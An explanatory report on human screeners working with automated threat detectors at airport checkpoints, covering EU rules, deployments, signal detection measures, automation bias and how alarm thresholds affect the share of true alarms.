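# Working with an automated threat detector: training, display design and operator attention

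## The screening task, the detector and the measures of success

An automated threat detector is software that analyses an image or another signal and raises an alarm where it finds signs of a threat. Airports run such software on X-ray images of baggage, and other organisations run it on camera feeds or network logs. Usually a person also looks at the same material and decides what happens next. Real threats are very rare, and the person and the software both miss some of them and sometimes flag harmless items. Whether the two together find more threats than either would alone depends on how good each one is and on how the person responds to the alarms. The main case here is cabin baggage at airports, because researchers have tested the working professionals, called screeners, who inspect it.

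### One bag through the checkpoint

A rucksack contains a laptop, a hairdryer, some clothes and, at the bottom, a folding knife that its owner has forgotten about. The owner puts the rucksack in a tray, and a belt carries it through a scanner. Dense material lets fewer X-rays through than light material, so the scanner records a kind of shadow picture. Scanners that measure at two or more energy levels capture more about the materials in the bag, and a look-up table then gives each type of material its own bright colour (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025, *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*).

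If the lane has a detector, it analyses the image at this point and marks whatever it classifies as suspect. The screener, who may sit at the lane or in a remote room, has seconds to decide whether to clear the bag. A bag that fails this primary screening goes to secondary screening, where a colleague tests it for traces of explosive or opens it. If the screener cannot tell whether the bag holds a prohibited article, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires the airport to reject the bag or to screen it again until the screener is satisfied.

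In those few seconds at the screen, the screener does two different tasks. Buser's (2023) doctoral thesis at the University of Basel, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes them as visual search and decision, in line with Spitz and Drury's 1978 two-component model. In the search, the screener has to look at the knife. In the decision, the screener has to recognise that the thin dark bar is a knife, rather than a pen or a hinge, and send the bag for further inspection. Either task can fail on its own. A screener may never look at the bottom of the rucksack, where the knife is, or may look straight at the knife and take it for a pen. A detector that draws a frame round the knife does much of the searching, but the screener still has to judge what is inside the frame.

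The job is also harder than search tasks in psychology laboratories, where participants typically know exactly what to look for. Buser points out that the list of prohibited items is very long and changes as new threats appear. Guns, knives and home-made bombs vary in shape, size and material, and everyday objects overlap them in the image. One bag can also hold several prohibited items, so screeners have to keep looking after they find the first.

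### Two kinds of detector

The older and far more common kind of detector at checkpoints responds to material. An explosives detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB, in the European abbreviation) must raise an alarm when a bag contains more than a set quantity of explosive or of certain chemicals, whatever their shape, position or orientation. The knife in the rucksack gives it no reason to alarm, since steel is not an explosive. European rules also require an alarm when an item prevents the analysis or the contents are too dense for it, so an alarm can mean that the machine found something or only that it could not examine part of the bag.

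A prohibited-item detector (APIDS, automated prohibited item detection system) identifies objects by their appearance. Developers train a neural network on X-ray images in which people have labelled prohibited items such as guns and knives. Given a new image, the network returns the class and location of each suspect object, typically marking the location with a rectangle. Cani and colleagues compared ten such networks on six public image collections. They list several difficulties: X-ray images have little texture and poor contrast, tightly packed objects overlap, scanner models differ, and the people the software is meant to catch can change what they carry. Real examples are also scarce. In one public collection of more than a million images, only 0.85% show a prohibited item. The comparison's scores are a poor guide to how detectors perform at an airport, because it covers flat, single-view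 images, while the products now certified for European checkpoints work on three-dimensional scans.

Either kind of detector can use learning software. Passenger Terminal Today's *Maastricht Aachen Airport becomes first in the world to operate AI-driven CT* (2026) describes a scanner for hold baggage that uses self-learning algorithms to keep up with new materials and ways of concealing them. The two kinds differ in the evidence they use, and therefore in the threats each can miss.

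Computed tomography (CT), which hospitals use to image the body in slices, changed the work of both software and screeners. A conventional scanner sends X-rays through the bag from one direction, so a knife under a laptop merges with the laptop in the image. A CT scanner combines many cross-sections into a three-dimensional image that shows the two objects separately and that a screener can rotate on the display. Cani and colleagues add that CT is slower and much more expensive, and that most X-ray scanners in use, across all settings, still produce flat images.

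CT gives screeners a richer image, but it also lets passengers leave more in their bags. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/187* (2015) required passengers to take out laptops for separate screening unless the explosives detector met a standard called C2 or higher. At new CT lanes in Frankfurt, according to AviationPros' *Frankfurt Airport*, passengers leave electronics and liquids in the bag, and throughput is around 30% higher than at the older checkpoints. How much of this increase comes from CT is unclear, because the same lanes let several passengers load trays at once and return the trays automatically.

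### Where prohibited-item detectors are in use in 2026

The best-documented deployment is at Frankfurt airport. The airport's operator, Fraport, announced in *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* that a prohibited-item detector was in regular operation on more than 50 CT scanners across all terminals, which it called a first in Europe. Passenger Terminal Today dates the announcement to 22 January 2026. Fraport has also organised and carried out the airport's security checks since 2023. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior described this arrangement in *Responsibility for aviation security checks at Frankfurt airport to be transferred* (2021), which left responsibility for security with the Federal Police. The police also support the new software, and Fraport quotes Kerstin Kohlmetz, president of the Federal Police office at the airport, on several months of joint testing whose results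 were used in the certification. The announcement gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate from those tests.

Certification in Europe has two layers. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of European states, runs a shared laboratory programme that tests equipment against common performance standards. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that passing those tests is not certification, which only the national authority can grant. ECAC's list of prohibited-item detectors, updated on 28 July (ECAC, 2026), includes two developers: SeeTrue, whose software runs on scanners from Analogic and Rapiscan, and Smiths Detection, whose software runs on its own scanners. Software from both developers meets Standard 1, one of the three standards in European rules. The list is two pages long, compared with 32 pages for the corresponding list of explosives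 detectors, updated earlier the same month (ECAC, 2026).

Frankfurt, whose scanners come from Smiths, went ahead before ECAC added Smiths' detector to its list on 10 April 2026. Fraport says the national certification cleared the way. According to Smiths' own account, published by ADS Group as *Smiths Detection's iCMORE APIDS is certified by German FPTC* (2025), the Federal Police's technology centre tested the software against EU Standard 1 and additional German requirements.

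Outside Germany, the public evidence is thinner and comes mostly from the sellers. SeeTrue (2026) reports a Dutch national certification in April 2025 and says that some unnamed airports already show screeners only the images with an alarm. *Smiths Detection wins ENAC certification for APIDS on Hi-Scan 6040 CTiX* (Passenger Terminal Today, July 2026) reports that Italy's civil aviation authority has certified the Smiths detector for all Italian airports. The certification permits airports to use the detector but doesn't show how many do.

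At Frankfurt, according to Fraport, checkpoint staff make the final decision about the items that the software detects. Under the 2023 regulation, the screener's authority depends on which detector raised the alarm. An alarm from a prohibited-item detector has to be resolved "to the satisfaction of the screener", who can therefore look at a marked hairdryer, for example, and let the bag go. After an alarm from an explosives detector, the airport must screen the bag again by another method, whatever the screener thinks of the image. However, if the airport installed the explosives detector before 1 July 2023 and uses it without a prohibited-item detector, the screener may clear the alarm, provided that the identity of the object is clear.

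For bags that go through an explosives detector, the regulation requires that either a screener views the image or a prohibited-item detector analyses it. An airport may therefore pass a bag that raises no alarm without anyone having looked at it, a protocol discussed in the section on resolving alarms. The statement that a person always decides is thus true for some alarms, but not necessarily for bags without one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other parts of the rules but did not change this passage.

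### Counting right and wrong decisions

Every decision about a bag has one of four outcomes. If the bag contains a threat, the screener either reports it (a hit) or lets it pass (a miss). If the bag is harmless, the screener either reports a threat (a false alarm) or lets it pass (a correct rejection). The hit rate is the share of threats that the screener reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that the screener reports as threats. The same outcomes and rates apply to a detector, and to a screener and detector working together.

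Accuracy, the percentage of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of performance when threats are rare. Suppose that 4 bags in 10,000 contain a threat, and that a screener has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. The screener finds three of the four threats and stops about 700 harmless bags, so 93% of the decisions are correct. A screener who passed every bag without looking would be correct 99.96% of the time, because almost all the bags are harmless. Accuracy also depends on how common threats are, even if the screener performs the same. In a test where half of the images contain a threat, the same hit and false-alarm rates give an accuracy of 84%.

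Prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain a threat. Buser summarises experiments in which people were less likely to detect targets when the targets were rarer. A test with many knives can therefore overstate how well a screener will detect them at work, where they are very rare. Prevalence also affects the positive predictive value, the probability that an alarm is true, which matters most for setting the alarm threshold. At a live checkpoint, nobody knows how many threats were missed, so a hit rate can't be calculated from ordinary traffic. Airports have to plant threats themselves, usually through threat image projection, which inserts stored images of threats into the stream of real bags.

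### Sensitivity and criterion

A screener can raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at will, so a change in either may not reflect a change in skill. A screener who has just heard about a missed gun, for example, may start to send every doubtful bag to secondary screening. This catches more threats and stops more harmless bags, but the screener is no better at telling them apart. Signal detection theory, which came out of research on perception in the 1950s and 1960s, separates this ability from the willingness to flag a bag.

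The theory assumes that each image gives the screener a weaker or stronger impression that a threat is present. Harmless bags mostly give weak impressions and threats mostly strong ones, but the two ranges overlap because a hairdryer can look like a pistol and a folded knife can look harmless. Plotted over many bags, the impressions form two bell curves, one for harmless bags and one for threats. The screener reports every bag whose impression is stronger than a threshold called the response criterion. A liberal criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms than a conservative one. Buser names several things that can shift the criterion, including how often threats appear, the consequences of each kind of error, and how confident the screener feels.

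Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves. The usual measure of it is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0; z(75%) is about 0.67 and z(7%) about −1.48. For the screener with 75% hits and 7% false alarms:

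d′ = 0.67 − (−1.48) = 2.15

A second screener who finds 86% of the threats and wrongly stops 14% of the harmless bags has a d′ of 2.16, practically the same as the first. The two can therefore tell threats from harmless bags equally well, and the second has a much higher hit rate only because they are readier to stop a bag. An airport may prefer that, but it also means twice as many needless searches. A detector has a sensitivity and a criterion too, but people choose its criterion by setting the alarm threshold.

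### Why X-ray studies often prefer d_a

The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Buser reports that several studies have cast doubt on this for X-ray images, including a series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007. The curve for threats seems to be wider. This is plausible because threats range from a pistol lying flat, which is unmistakable, to a knife seen edge-on, which is almost invisible.

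The measure d_a, which Simpson and Fitter proposed in 1973, allows for unequal widths. It needs one more number, the slope s, which is the width (standard deviation) of the harmless curve divided by that of the threat curve:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

If the widths are equal, s is 1 and d_a equals d′. For X-ray inspection, recent studies have found that a slope of 0.6 fits. With that slope, the screener with a 75% hit rate and a 7% false alarm rate has a d_a of about 1.89. The same screener's d′ is 2.15, but the lower d_a does not mean worse performance, because the two measures are on different scales. For the same reason, a d′ from one study is not comparable with a d_a from another.

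The practical consequence shows up when the criterion moves. Assume that the slope really is 0.6, and let the same screener, with the same ability, become stricter or more lenient:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ | d_a (slope 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62.9% | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| 7% | 75.0% | 2.15 | 1.89 |
| 20% | 85.4% | 1.90 | 1.89 |

Only the screener's readiness to stop a bag changes in this table, yet d′ moves from 1.90 to 2.38. If screeners became more cautious about rejecting bags after being given a detector, a researcher could mistake that change for a gain in sensitivity, and could just as easily mistake a greater readiness to reject bags for a loss.

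In a laboratory experiment with screeners, Buser varied the prevalence of threats and computed both measures. A change in prevalence should shift people's criterion but not their ability, so a good measure of ability should stay the same when threats become rarer. Buser concluded that d_a is a valid measure for X-ray inspection. However, d_aAssumes a slope of 0.6, which most users have to take from earlier experiments because they can't estimate the slope from a single pair of hit rate and false-alarm rate. If the true slope in their task is different, d_a also changes with prevalence, though probably less than d′.

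### Compliance, reliance and two ways to go wrong

When a screener works with a detector, the screener's decision also depends on what the detector did. The earlier example of the rucksack with the hairdryer and the forgotten knife can illustrate this.

Compliance means acting on an alarm. A screener complies, for example, by sending the bag to secondary screening after the detector marks the knife. Compliance can be right or wrong. If the rucksack held no knife and the detector marked the hairdryer as a gun, a screener who sent the bag on would still be complying, but the search would be needless.

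Now suppose that the detector stays silent. Reliance means that the screener takes the silence as a sign that the bag is safe, looks at the image quickly and lets the bag go. This is harmless for most bags and saves time, which is one of the reasons for buying a detector. Here, however, it leads to an omission error, because the screener misses the knife when the detector fails to alarm. Compliance and reliance should be distinguished because a screener may show a lot of one and little of the other, for instance by opening every bag that the detector marks while still checking every unmarked bag with care.

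The third possibility, a miscue, is worse. The detector marks the hairdryer, but the knife is elsewhere in the same image, unmarked. The screener correctly concludes that the marked object is a hairdryer, stops searching and passes the bag. If the screener instead believes the alarm and sends the bag on, a colleague who opens it may well find the knife. A scoring system that counts whole bags would then record a hit, even though the screener never saw the knife and the detector marked the wrong object. Studies of miscues therefore need to record where in the image the screener thought the threat was.

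An omission error also requires that the screener missed the knife because the detector gave no alarm, which is hard to establish. Many screeners would have missed that knife with no detector in the lane. To isolate the detector's effect, an experimenter has to show comparable screeners the same images with and without it, and count how many more knives they miss when it is present but gives no alarm.

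## Measuring what the detector adds to experienced screeners

To judge what a detector adds, a buyer needs to know how many threats screeners find without it, how many they find with it, and how many it finds alone, all on the same images. Suppose screeners alone find 60% of the threats in a test, the detector alone finds 85%, and the two together find 70%, all at the same false-alarm rate. The detector has raised the screeners' hit rate by ten percentage points, which is a reason to buy it. But the combined hit rate is fifteen points below the detector's own because the screeners dismissed correct alarms, which is a reason to change how they deal with alarms. A buyer would not see this loss if the trial left out the detector's own score.

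Overall averages can mislead too. An explosives detector is not built to find knives, so its benefit looks smaller in a test with many knives than in one with only explosives. The detector also has little to add when a screener already finds nearly every bomb. The buyer therefore needs the three figures separately for each type of threat and for new and experienced staff. The buyer also needs the false-alarm rate that goes with each hit rate.

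### Bombs and bare explosives

A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually with wires between them. Screeners learn to recognise these parts in computer-based training. A bare explosive is the charge without the other parts, which an attacker could add after the checkpoint. *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA) in Zurich, reports that a bare explosive often looks like a harmless lump of organic material and that even well-trained screeners can find it hard to detect.

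*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with screeners from two international airports. The experiments compared screening without a detector to two ways of using an explosives detector. In on-screen alarm resolution, the screener looks at the alarmed image and decides whether the bag may pass. In automated decision, every alarmed bag goes to secondary screening, whatever the screener thinks. The experienced screeners detected bombs well without any help, and the detector improved only their detection of bare explosives. Among screeners with one year on the job, the detector substantially improved detection of both bombs and bare explosives.

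The detector may have made up for missing practice, but the screeners at the two airports differed in their familiarity with automated aids as well as in their years of work, and the experiments can't separate the effects of the two. Automated decision also gave better detection than on-screen resolution, but slightly more false alarms, so the detector's benefit depends on the protocol as well as on the screener.

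In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 screeners on a simulated checkpoint task with three versions of an explosives detector. The version closest to the machines then in use found 86% of the explosives and gave false alarms on 20% of the harmless bags. Another found about 60%, with false alarms on 5%. The weakest found 21%, also with false alarms on 5%. It simulated an airport that switches a good detector on for only a quarter of the bags.

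The choice of detector made little difference for bombs. CASRA reports that the screeners and the detector together found between 79% and 88% of the bombs, even when the detector marked only 21% of them. Bare explosives were harder for the screeners, who were also less confident about them, and the two better detectors helped a lot. Yet screeners working with the 86% detector dismissed about half of its true alarms on bare explosives, so together they found far fewer of these explosives than the detector would have found alone.

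The detector has most to offer on threats that screeners can't recognise, but on those threats screeners are also least able to tell a true alarm from a false one, so people and software don't simply cover each other's weaknesses. How much of the detector's benefit is lost also depends on how often its alarms are false, and therefore on the alarm threshold. CASRA noted in 2021 that some newer machines had hit rates above 80% with false alarms on fewer than 10% of bags, so the loss may be smaller with current equipment.

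### Guns and knives

For guns and knives, the most direct evidence on experience comes from *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), which compared professionals with complete beginners. In the experiment, 30 certified screeners and 31 students viewed X-ray images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group had an aid that could put a red frame round the whole bag or round the suspect object, and they could switch it off. The aid was right 75% of the time. It always raised an alarm when there was a threat, but it also raised false alarms and sometimes framed the wrong object. Participants had to click on the threat before rejecting a bag, so the researchers could check whether they had found it.

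The study gives d′ and the response criterion c, which here measures how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the two bell curves. A positive c means that people are reluctant to reject a bag. Approximate hit and false-alarm rates follow from these two numbers:

z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c

z(false-alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c

The first three rows of the table come from the study. The last three are estimates from the group averages, using the slope of 0.6 for d_a.

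| | Screeners, no aid | Screeners, aid | Students, no aid | Students, aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Criterion c | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Threats marked in the right place | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Hit rate (estimate) | 76% | 84% | 48% | 67% |
| False-alarm rate (estimate) | 6% | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| d_a (estimate) | 2.01 | 2.18 | 0.81 | 1.30 |

Chavaillaz and colleagues summarise their result using d′, by which the aid helped the students but not the screeners. But the aid also made both groups readier to reject a bag, and d′ tends to understate a gain after such a shift. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites recent studies that favour d_a for X-ray tasks. By that measure, the screeners improved by about 0.17 and the students by about 0.49. The screeners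 may therefore have benefited slightly, perhaps a third as much as the students, which fits the results as well as no benefit does.

Some of the screeners' extra hits were probably lucky, because they rejected a bag that contained a threat but had apparently clicked on something harmless in it. Their estimated hit rate rose by about eight percentage points, but the share of threats they marked in the right place rose by less than four.

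The experiment was small, with 15 people in each group after the researchers excluded one student. The difference between the two groups' gains in d′ narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), although the difference in locating threats was significant (p = 0.009). The screeners, though called experts, had worked in baggage screening for only 16.5 months on average, and none for more than three years. The images were grey because beginners don't know what the colours mean, so the screeners lacked a cue they use every day.

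Chavaillaz and colleagues expected the students to follow the aid more closely than the screeners, but the screeners followed it more closely. Screeners rejected 76% of the bags that set off the aid's alarm, compared with 58% for students, and cleared 96% of the bags that did not, compared with 88% for students. The two groups reported about the same level of trust in the aid. The researchers suggest that screeners used the aid to confirm what they had already decided, while students used it as a guide, but they did not ask participants how they used it.

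Skill alone could also explain this pattern. A screener who spots a knife unaided and rejects the bag counts as complying if the aid also raised an alarm. Because this aid never missed a threat, anyone who is good at recognising harmless bags will also appear to rely on its silence. Better screeners would therefore score higher on both measures even if they ignored the aid completely. Three of the 15 screeners left the aid switched off throughout, and the researchers excluded them from these figures.

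### The best that a team could do

Whether a gain is large or small depends on how much was possible. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) treat the person and the aid as two judges of the same image and calculate how sensitive the team would be under various rules for combining their judgements.

Take a person with a d′ of 1.5 and a detector that is right on 93% of the harmless images and 93% of the threats. Since z(93%) is about 1.48, the detector's d′ is about 2.95. Suppose that both judges report how strong their evidence is, and that the team adds the two reports together after giving each a weight, a for the person and b for the detector. Each judge's evidence varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 1. For the weighted sum, the distance between the harmless curve and the threat curve is a × d′(human) + b × d′(aid),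 and the standard deviation is √(a² + b²). Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives the team's sensitivity. It is greatest when each judge's weight is proportional to that judge's own d′, and it then equals:

d′(team) = √(d′(human)² + d′(aid)²) = √(1.5² + 2.95²) ≈ 3.3

Even a judge who is much weaker than the detector can therefore improve the result, as long as the team gives that judge a small weight. But the formula assumes that the two judges make their mistakes independently. That is doubtful for a prohibited-item detector, which works from the same shapes as the screener, so both may miss a knife seen edge-on. An explosives detector responds to material, so its misses probably overlap less with the screener's. CASRA's newsletter mentions bombs that such detectors miss and only a person looking at the image can find.

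A red frame also carries less information than the formula requires, because it only signals yes or no. Screeners can best use such an alarm by still judging the image themselves, but requiring much less evidence to report a threat when the frame appears than when it doesn't. Robinson and Sorkin described this strategy in 1985 as the contingent criterion model. In the example, with threats in half of the images, even this strategy brings the team's d′ only to about 3.0, barely above the detector's 2.95.

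The following table applies several of the rules in Bartlett and McCarley's paper to the same example. It assumes that the person and the detector each make the two kinds of error equally often when they work alone.

| How the decision comes about | d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted evidence from both | 3.3 | 95% | 5% |
| Best use of a yes-or-no alarm | 3.0 | 94% | 6% |
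| Detector alone | 2.95 | 93% | 7% |
| Person defers to the detector on 93% of images | 2.8 | 92% | 8% |
| Reject the bag if either one flags it | 2.7 | 98% | 28% |
| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | 2.1 | 85% | 15% |
| Person alone | 1.5 | 77% | 23% |

### How close real users come

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports three experiments in which people looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images, with and without a 93%-reliable aid that displayed its advice in words. Performance with the aid was closest to what the worst rule the researchers considered would produce, in which the person defers to the aid at random half of the time. Performance changed little between experiments, although the researchers varied when the advice appeared, how certain people could be about the target and how common threats were.

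In the worked example, the coin toss gives a hit rate of 85%, whereas the detector alone would have reached 93%. The person still does much better with the aid than without it, with d′ rising from 1.5 to 2.1. In a trial that compared only aided with unaided people, the aid would look like a clear success.

The same pattern had appeared in a more abstract task. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with 52% of the dots in one colour on average and 48% in the other. Participants had a 93%-reliable aid and performed close to the two least efficient rules, whether the aid gave only a verdict or also showed how strong its evidence was. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of people combined their judgements considerably more efficiently than people and aids did, even though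 the aid had a d′ of 3. People seem to use advice badly when it comes from a machine, or at least to use less of it than they should.

These results don't mean that people decide at random. Someone who tries to follow the aid only on doubtful images, but misjudges which ones are doubtful, could get the same score. The experiments with dots and knives also did not test working screeners.

Under the coin-toss rule, the team's hit rate and false-alarm rate are each the average of the person's and the detector's, so the detector improves the team's performance only if it is better than the person. As screeners improve with experience, the same detector therefore helps them less and may eventually harm their performance, even if they treat its advice the same way as before.

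An experiment by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, closely fits this prediction, although it was not designed to test it. They asked 45 beginners to search X-ray images for guns and knives by moving a small window across the picture with the mouse. In half of the trials, participants had an aid that was right 85% of the time. They were correct on 88.3% of the images alone and 86.3% with the aid, close to the 86.7% midpoint between their unaided accuracy and the aid's. One match can't establish how people reached their decisions, but the experiment does show that an aid with 85% accuracy can make decisions slightly less accurate. Most of the aid's mistakes were false alarms, and participants' sensitivity did not change significantly.

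Rieger and colleagues found no sign that time pressure made people depend more on an aid. They gave some participants ten seconds per image and others five. Those with five seconds were less accurate (83.7% against 90.4%) and, in particular, missed more threats. Relying more on the aid might have helped them, since their average sensitivity across aided and unaided trials (d_a) was 1.96, below the 2.59 that the aid achieved alone. Participants with ten seconds reached 2.81. Earlier experiments by Rice and colleagues did find that people follow an aid more closely when they are in a hurry, but with far tighter deadlines. Airports therefore can't count on busy screeners to defer to the software at the right moment.

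The aid changed how people searched. On images without a threat, participants stopped earlier and uncovered less of the picture when they had its advice. Stopping early saves time when the aid is right, but could lead to an omission error when the aid misses a threat.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, reports more encouraging results. In a simulated subway checkpoint, 18 graduate students worked with aids that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. With a plain yes-or-no alarm, the students and the aid together were more sensitive than the aid alone at every accuracy level, by about 70% with the weakest aid, 41% with the middle one and 11% with the best. People using a coin-toss strategy could have beaten the best aid only if they were better than it on their own.

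This result calls for caution, partly because only six people worked with each aid. Zhou did not test them without one, so their unaided accuracy is unknown. He also excluded a participant who was less accurate than the aid, reasoning that this person had misunderstood or disregarded the instructions. That may be so, but other experiments have found that attentive people also do worse than their aid, and removing such a case makes the teams look better. However, Zhou told participants in advance how reliable their aid was, whereas Chavaillaz and colleagues told theirs only that it might sometimes fail. Knowing the figure may help people weigh the advice properly.

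### Experience and wrong advice

An experienced screener could still be useful alongside a good detector if experience protected against the detector's mistakes. The danger is automation bias, the habit of letting a machine's output replace one's own judgement. It also occurs outside airports. Bartlett and McCarley cite a 2004 study of mammogram reading by Alberdi and colleagues as an example of people doing worse with an aid than without one.

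In the 2020 experiment by Hügli and colleagues, the weakest detector marked only 21 of every 100 bombs, but the professional screeners working with it found at least 79. Even if they found all 21 marked bombs, they must also have found at least 58 of the 79 unmarked ones, or about 73%. They evidently kept searching when the detector marked nothing.

Two years later, the same team got a very different result in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022; the first author's name also appears as Hügli). They tested 100 professional screeners on threats hidden inside laptops and other electrical devices. The simulated explosives detector found 75% of the bombs and alarmed on 9% of the harmless images. When the devices lay separately in trays, the detector helped screeners find more bombs. When the devices stayed inside bags, screeners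 dismissed many alarms and missed many bombs. They also missed most of the bombs that the detector had not marked, which Huegli and colleagues attributed to relying on the detector too much.

Two differences between the experiments may explain the contrast. A laptop hides the wires and detonator that screeners look for to recognise a bomb, so they were much less likely to notice one themselves. The detector in the later experiment was also right far more often when it raised no alarm, and a detector that rarely misses gives people little reason to check. Huegli and colleagues cite earlier research in which omission errors were more frequent when the task was harder and when the aid missed fewer targets.

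Over-reliance may be only part of the explanation, though. The unaided comparison group saw the devices only in trays. For devices inside bags, the experiment therefore can't show whether screeners missed a bomb because they trusted the detector when it marked nothing, or because they looked carefully and saw only a laptop. Each screener also saw only 16 images with a bomb, and with a hit rate of 75% the detector would have left about four of them unmarked.

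Experience seems to help screeners catch a threat the detector has missed when they can recognise it unaided. It helps much less when the threat is hard to see, which is when an airport would most want a second check. The professionals in the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues relied more on their aid, but this isn't evidence of a weakness, because the aid never missed a threat and relying on it when it gave no alarm could do no harm. The experiment therefore can't show how they would have coped with an aid that did miss one.

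### Evidence from outside the simulator

Adrian Schwaninger, the chairman of CASRA, co-authored all four papers that tested professional screeners with a detector. The findings on experienced staff therefore still need confirmation from an independent group, though few other researchers seem to have comparable access to working screeners. Three of the four papers also concern explosives detectors, while the newest products on the market are designed to detect guns and knives.

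CASRA's 2025 eye-tracking experiment should help with the second problem. It recorded where screeners looked while inspecting cabin baggage, and how long they looked at threats, with and without a prohibited-item detector. The recordings could show whether screeners keep searching the rest of the bag after looking at a marked object, which can't be determined from hit rates alone. CASRA has promised to share the findings once its analysis is complete. As of July 2026, its publication list included no 2025 paper on the experiment.

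There is even less evidence from live checkpoints. Fraport's announcement about Frankfurt gave no hit rates. The closest thing to field data comes from China, where Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, compared the decisions of inspectors and a machine on 33,819 images from one inspection site. Their counts imply that the inspectors found about 90% of the threats and the machine about 96%, with false alarms on about 5% and 20% of the harmless images. Because the machine had four times the false-alarm rate, much of its higher hit rate could be due to a more lenient criterion. Both hit rates are also too high by an unknown amount, because the counts leave out any threat that the inspectors and the machine both missed.

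## Setting the alarm threshold

A detector scores how strongly part of an image resembles a threat and marks that part if the score exceeds the alarm threshold. A higher threshold would have given the machine at the Chinese inspection site fewer false alarms, but also fewer hits. Moving the threshold changes the balance between misses and false alarms without changing sensitivity, just as a shift in a screener's response criterion does.

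Designers usually set the threshold low because a missed threat seems much worse than a needless alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related work to this "fail-safe approach". But screeners who have seen hundreds of false alarms may start to dismiss true ones as well, which is called the cry-wolf effect. A lower threshold can therefore raise the detector's hit rate without increasing the number of threats that the screener and detector find together.

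### How often an alarm is true

The positive predictive value (PPV) depends on the prevalence p, the detector's hit rate H and its false-alarm rate F. Of all bags, a share pH contains a threat and sets off an alarm, and a share (1 − p)F is harmless and sets one off anyway. The PPV is the true alarms divided by all alarms:

PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The detector that Huegli and colleagues simulated for their experiment with laptops had a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. If 4.2% of bags contain a bomb, then 420 of every 10,000 bags do, and the detector marks 315 of them. It also alarms on about 862 of the 9,580 harmless bags. So 315 of about 1,177 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 0.27.

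Now suppose that one bag in a million contains a bomb. Nobody knows the real figure, but it is surely closer to this than to 4.2%. Per million bags, the same detector would raise about 90,000 false alarms and have a 75% chance of flagging the one bomb, or about 120,000 false alarms for each true one.

Screeners see more threats than that because airports plant them. CASRA estimates that 1–2% of the X-ray images at a checkpoint contain explosives once stored threat images and covert tests are included. The table below shows how much a higher threshold can improve the PPV. It assumes that the detector has a d′ of 1.9 and equally wide bell curves, and that planted explosives set off the alarm as often as real ones would.

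| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | PPV if 2% of bags hold an explosive | False alarms per true alarm if one bag in a million does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 0.08 | 234,000 |
| 10% | 73% | 0.13 | 137,000 |
| 5% | 60% | 0.20 | 83,000 |
| 2% | 44% | 0.31 | 46,000 |
| 1% | 34% | 0.41 | 30,000 |

The PPV rises fivefold from the top row to the bottom row, but in the bottom row the detector misses two-thirds of the explosives and most of its alarms are still false. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to pH / (1 − p). With a hit rate of 80%, that is about 1.6% if 2% of bags hold an explosive, and less than one alarm per million harmless bags if one bag in a million does. In 2021, airports and manufacturers were telling CASRA that CT-based detectors might soon have false-alarm rates below 5%. Such rates would spare staff many searches, but a detector with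 80% hits and 5% false alarms still has a PPV of only about 0.25 at the prevalence that planted threats create.

### One detector at two thresholds

Hügli and colleagues used three simulated explosives detectors in a 2020 experiment. Two had practically the same d′, but one alarmed far more readily, so they were in effect the same detector at two thresholds. The third had a much lower d′. The d′ values in the table are derived from the hit and false-alarm rates, and the other figures are CASRA's.

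| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | PPV | Alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 28% |
| 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 48% |
| 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 32% |

How much a detector helped with bare explosives depended on its d′, but screeners' compliance with its alarms depended on the PPV. Screeners acted on about half the alarms when half were true and about three in ten when three in ten were true, whether the detector was good or poor.

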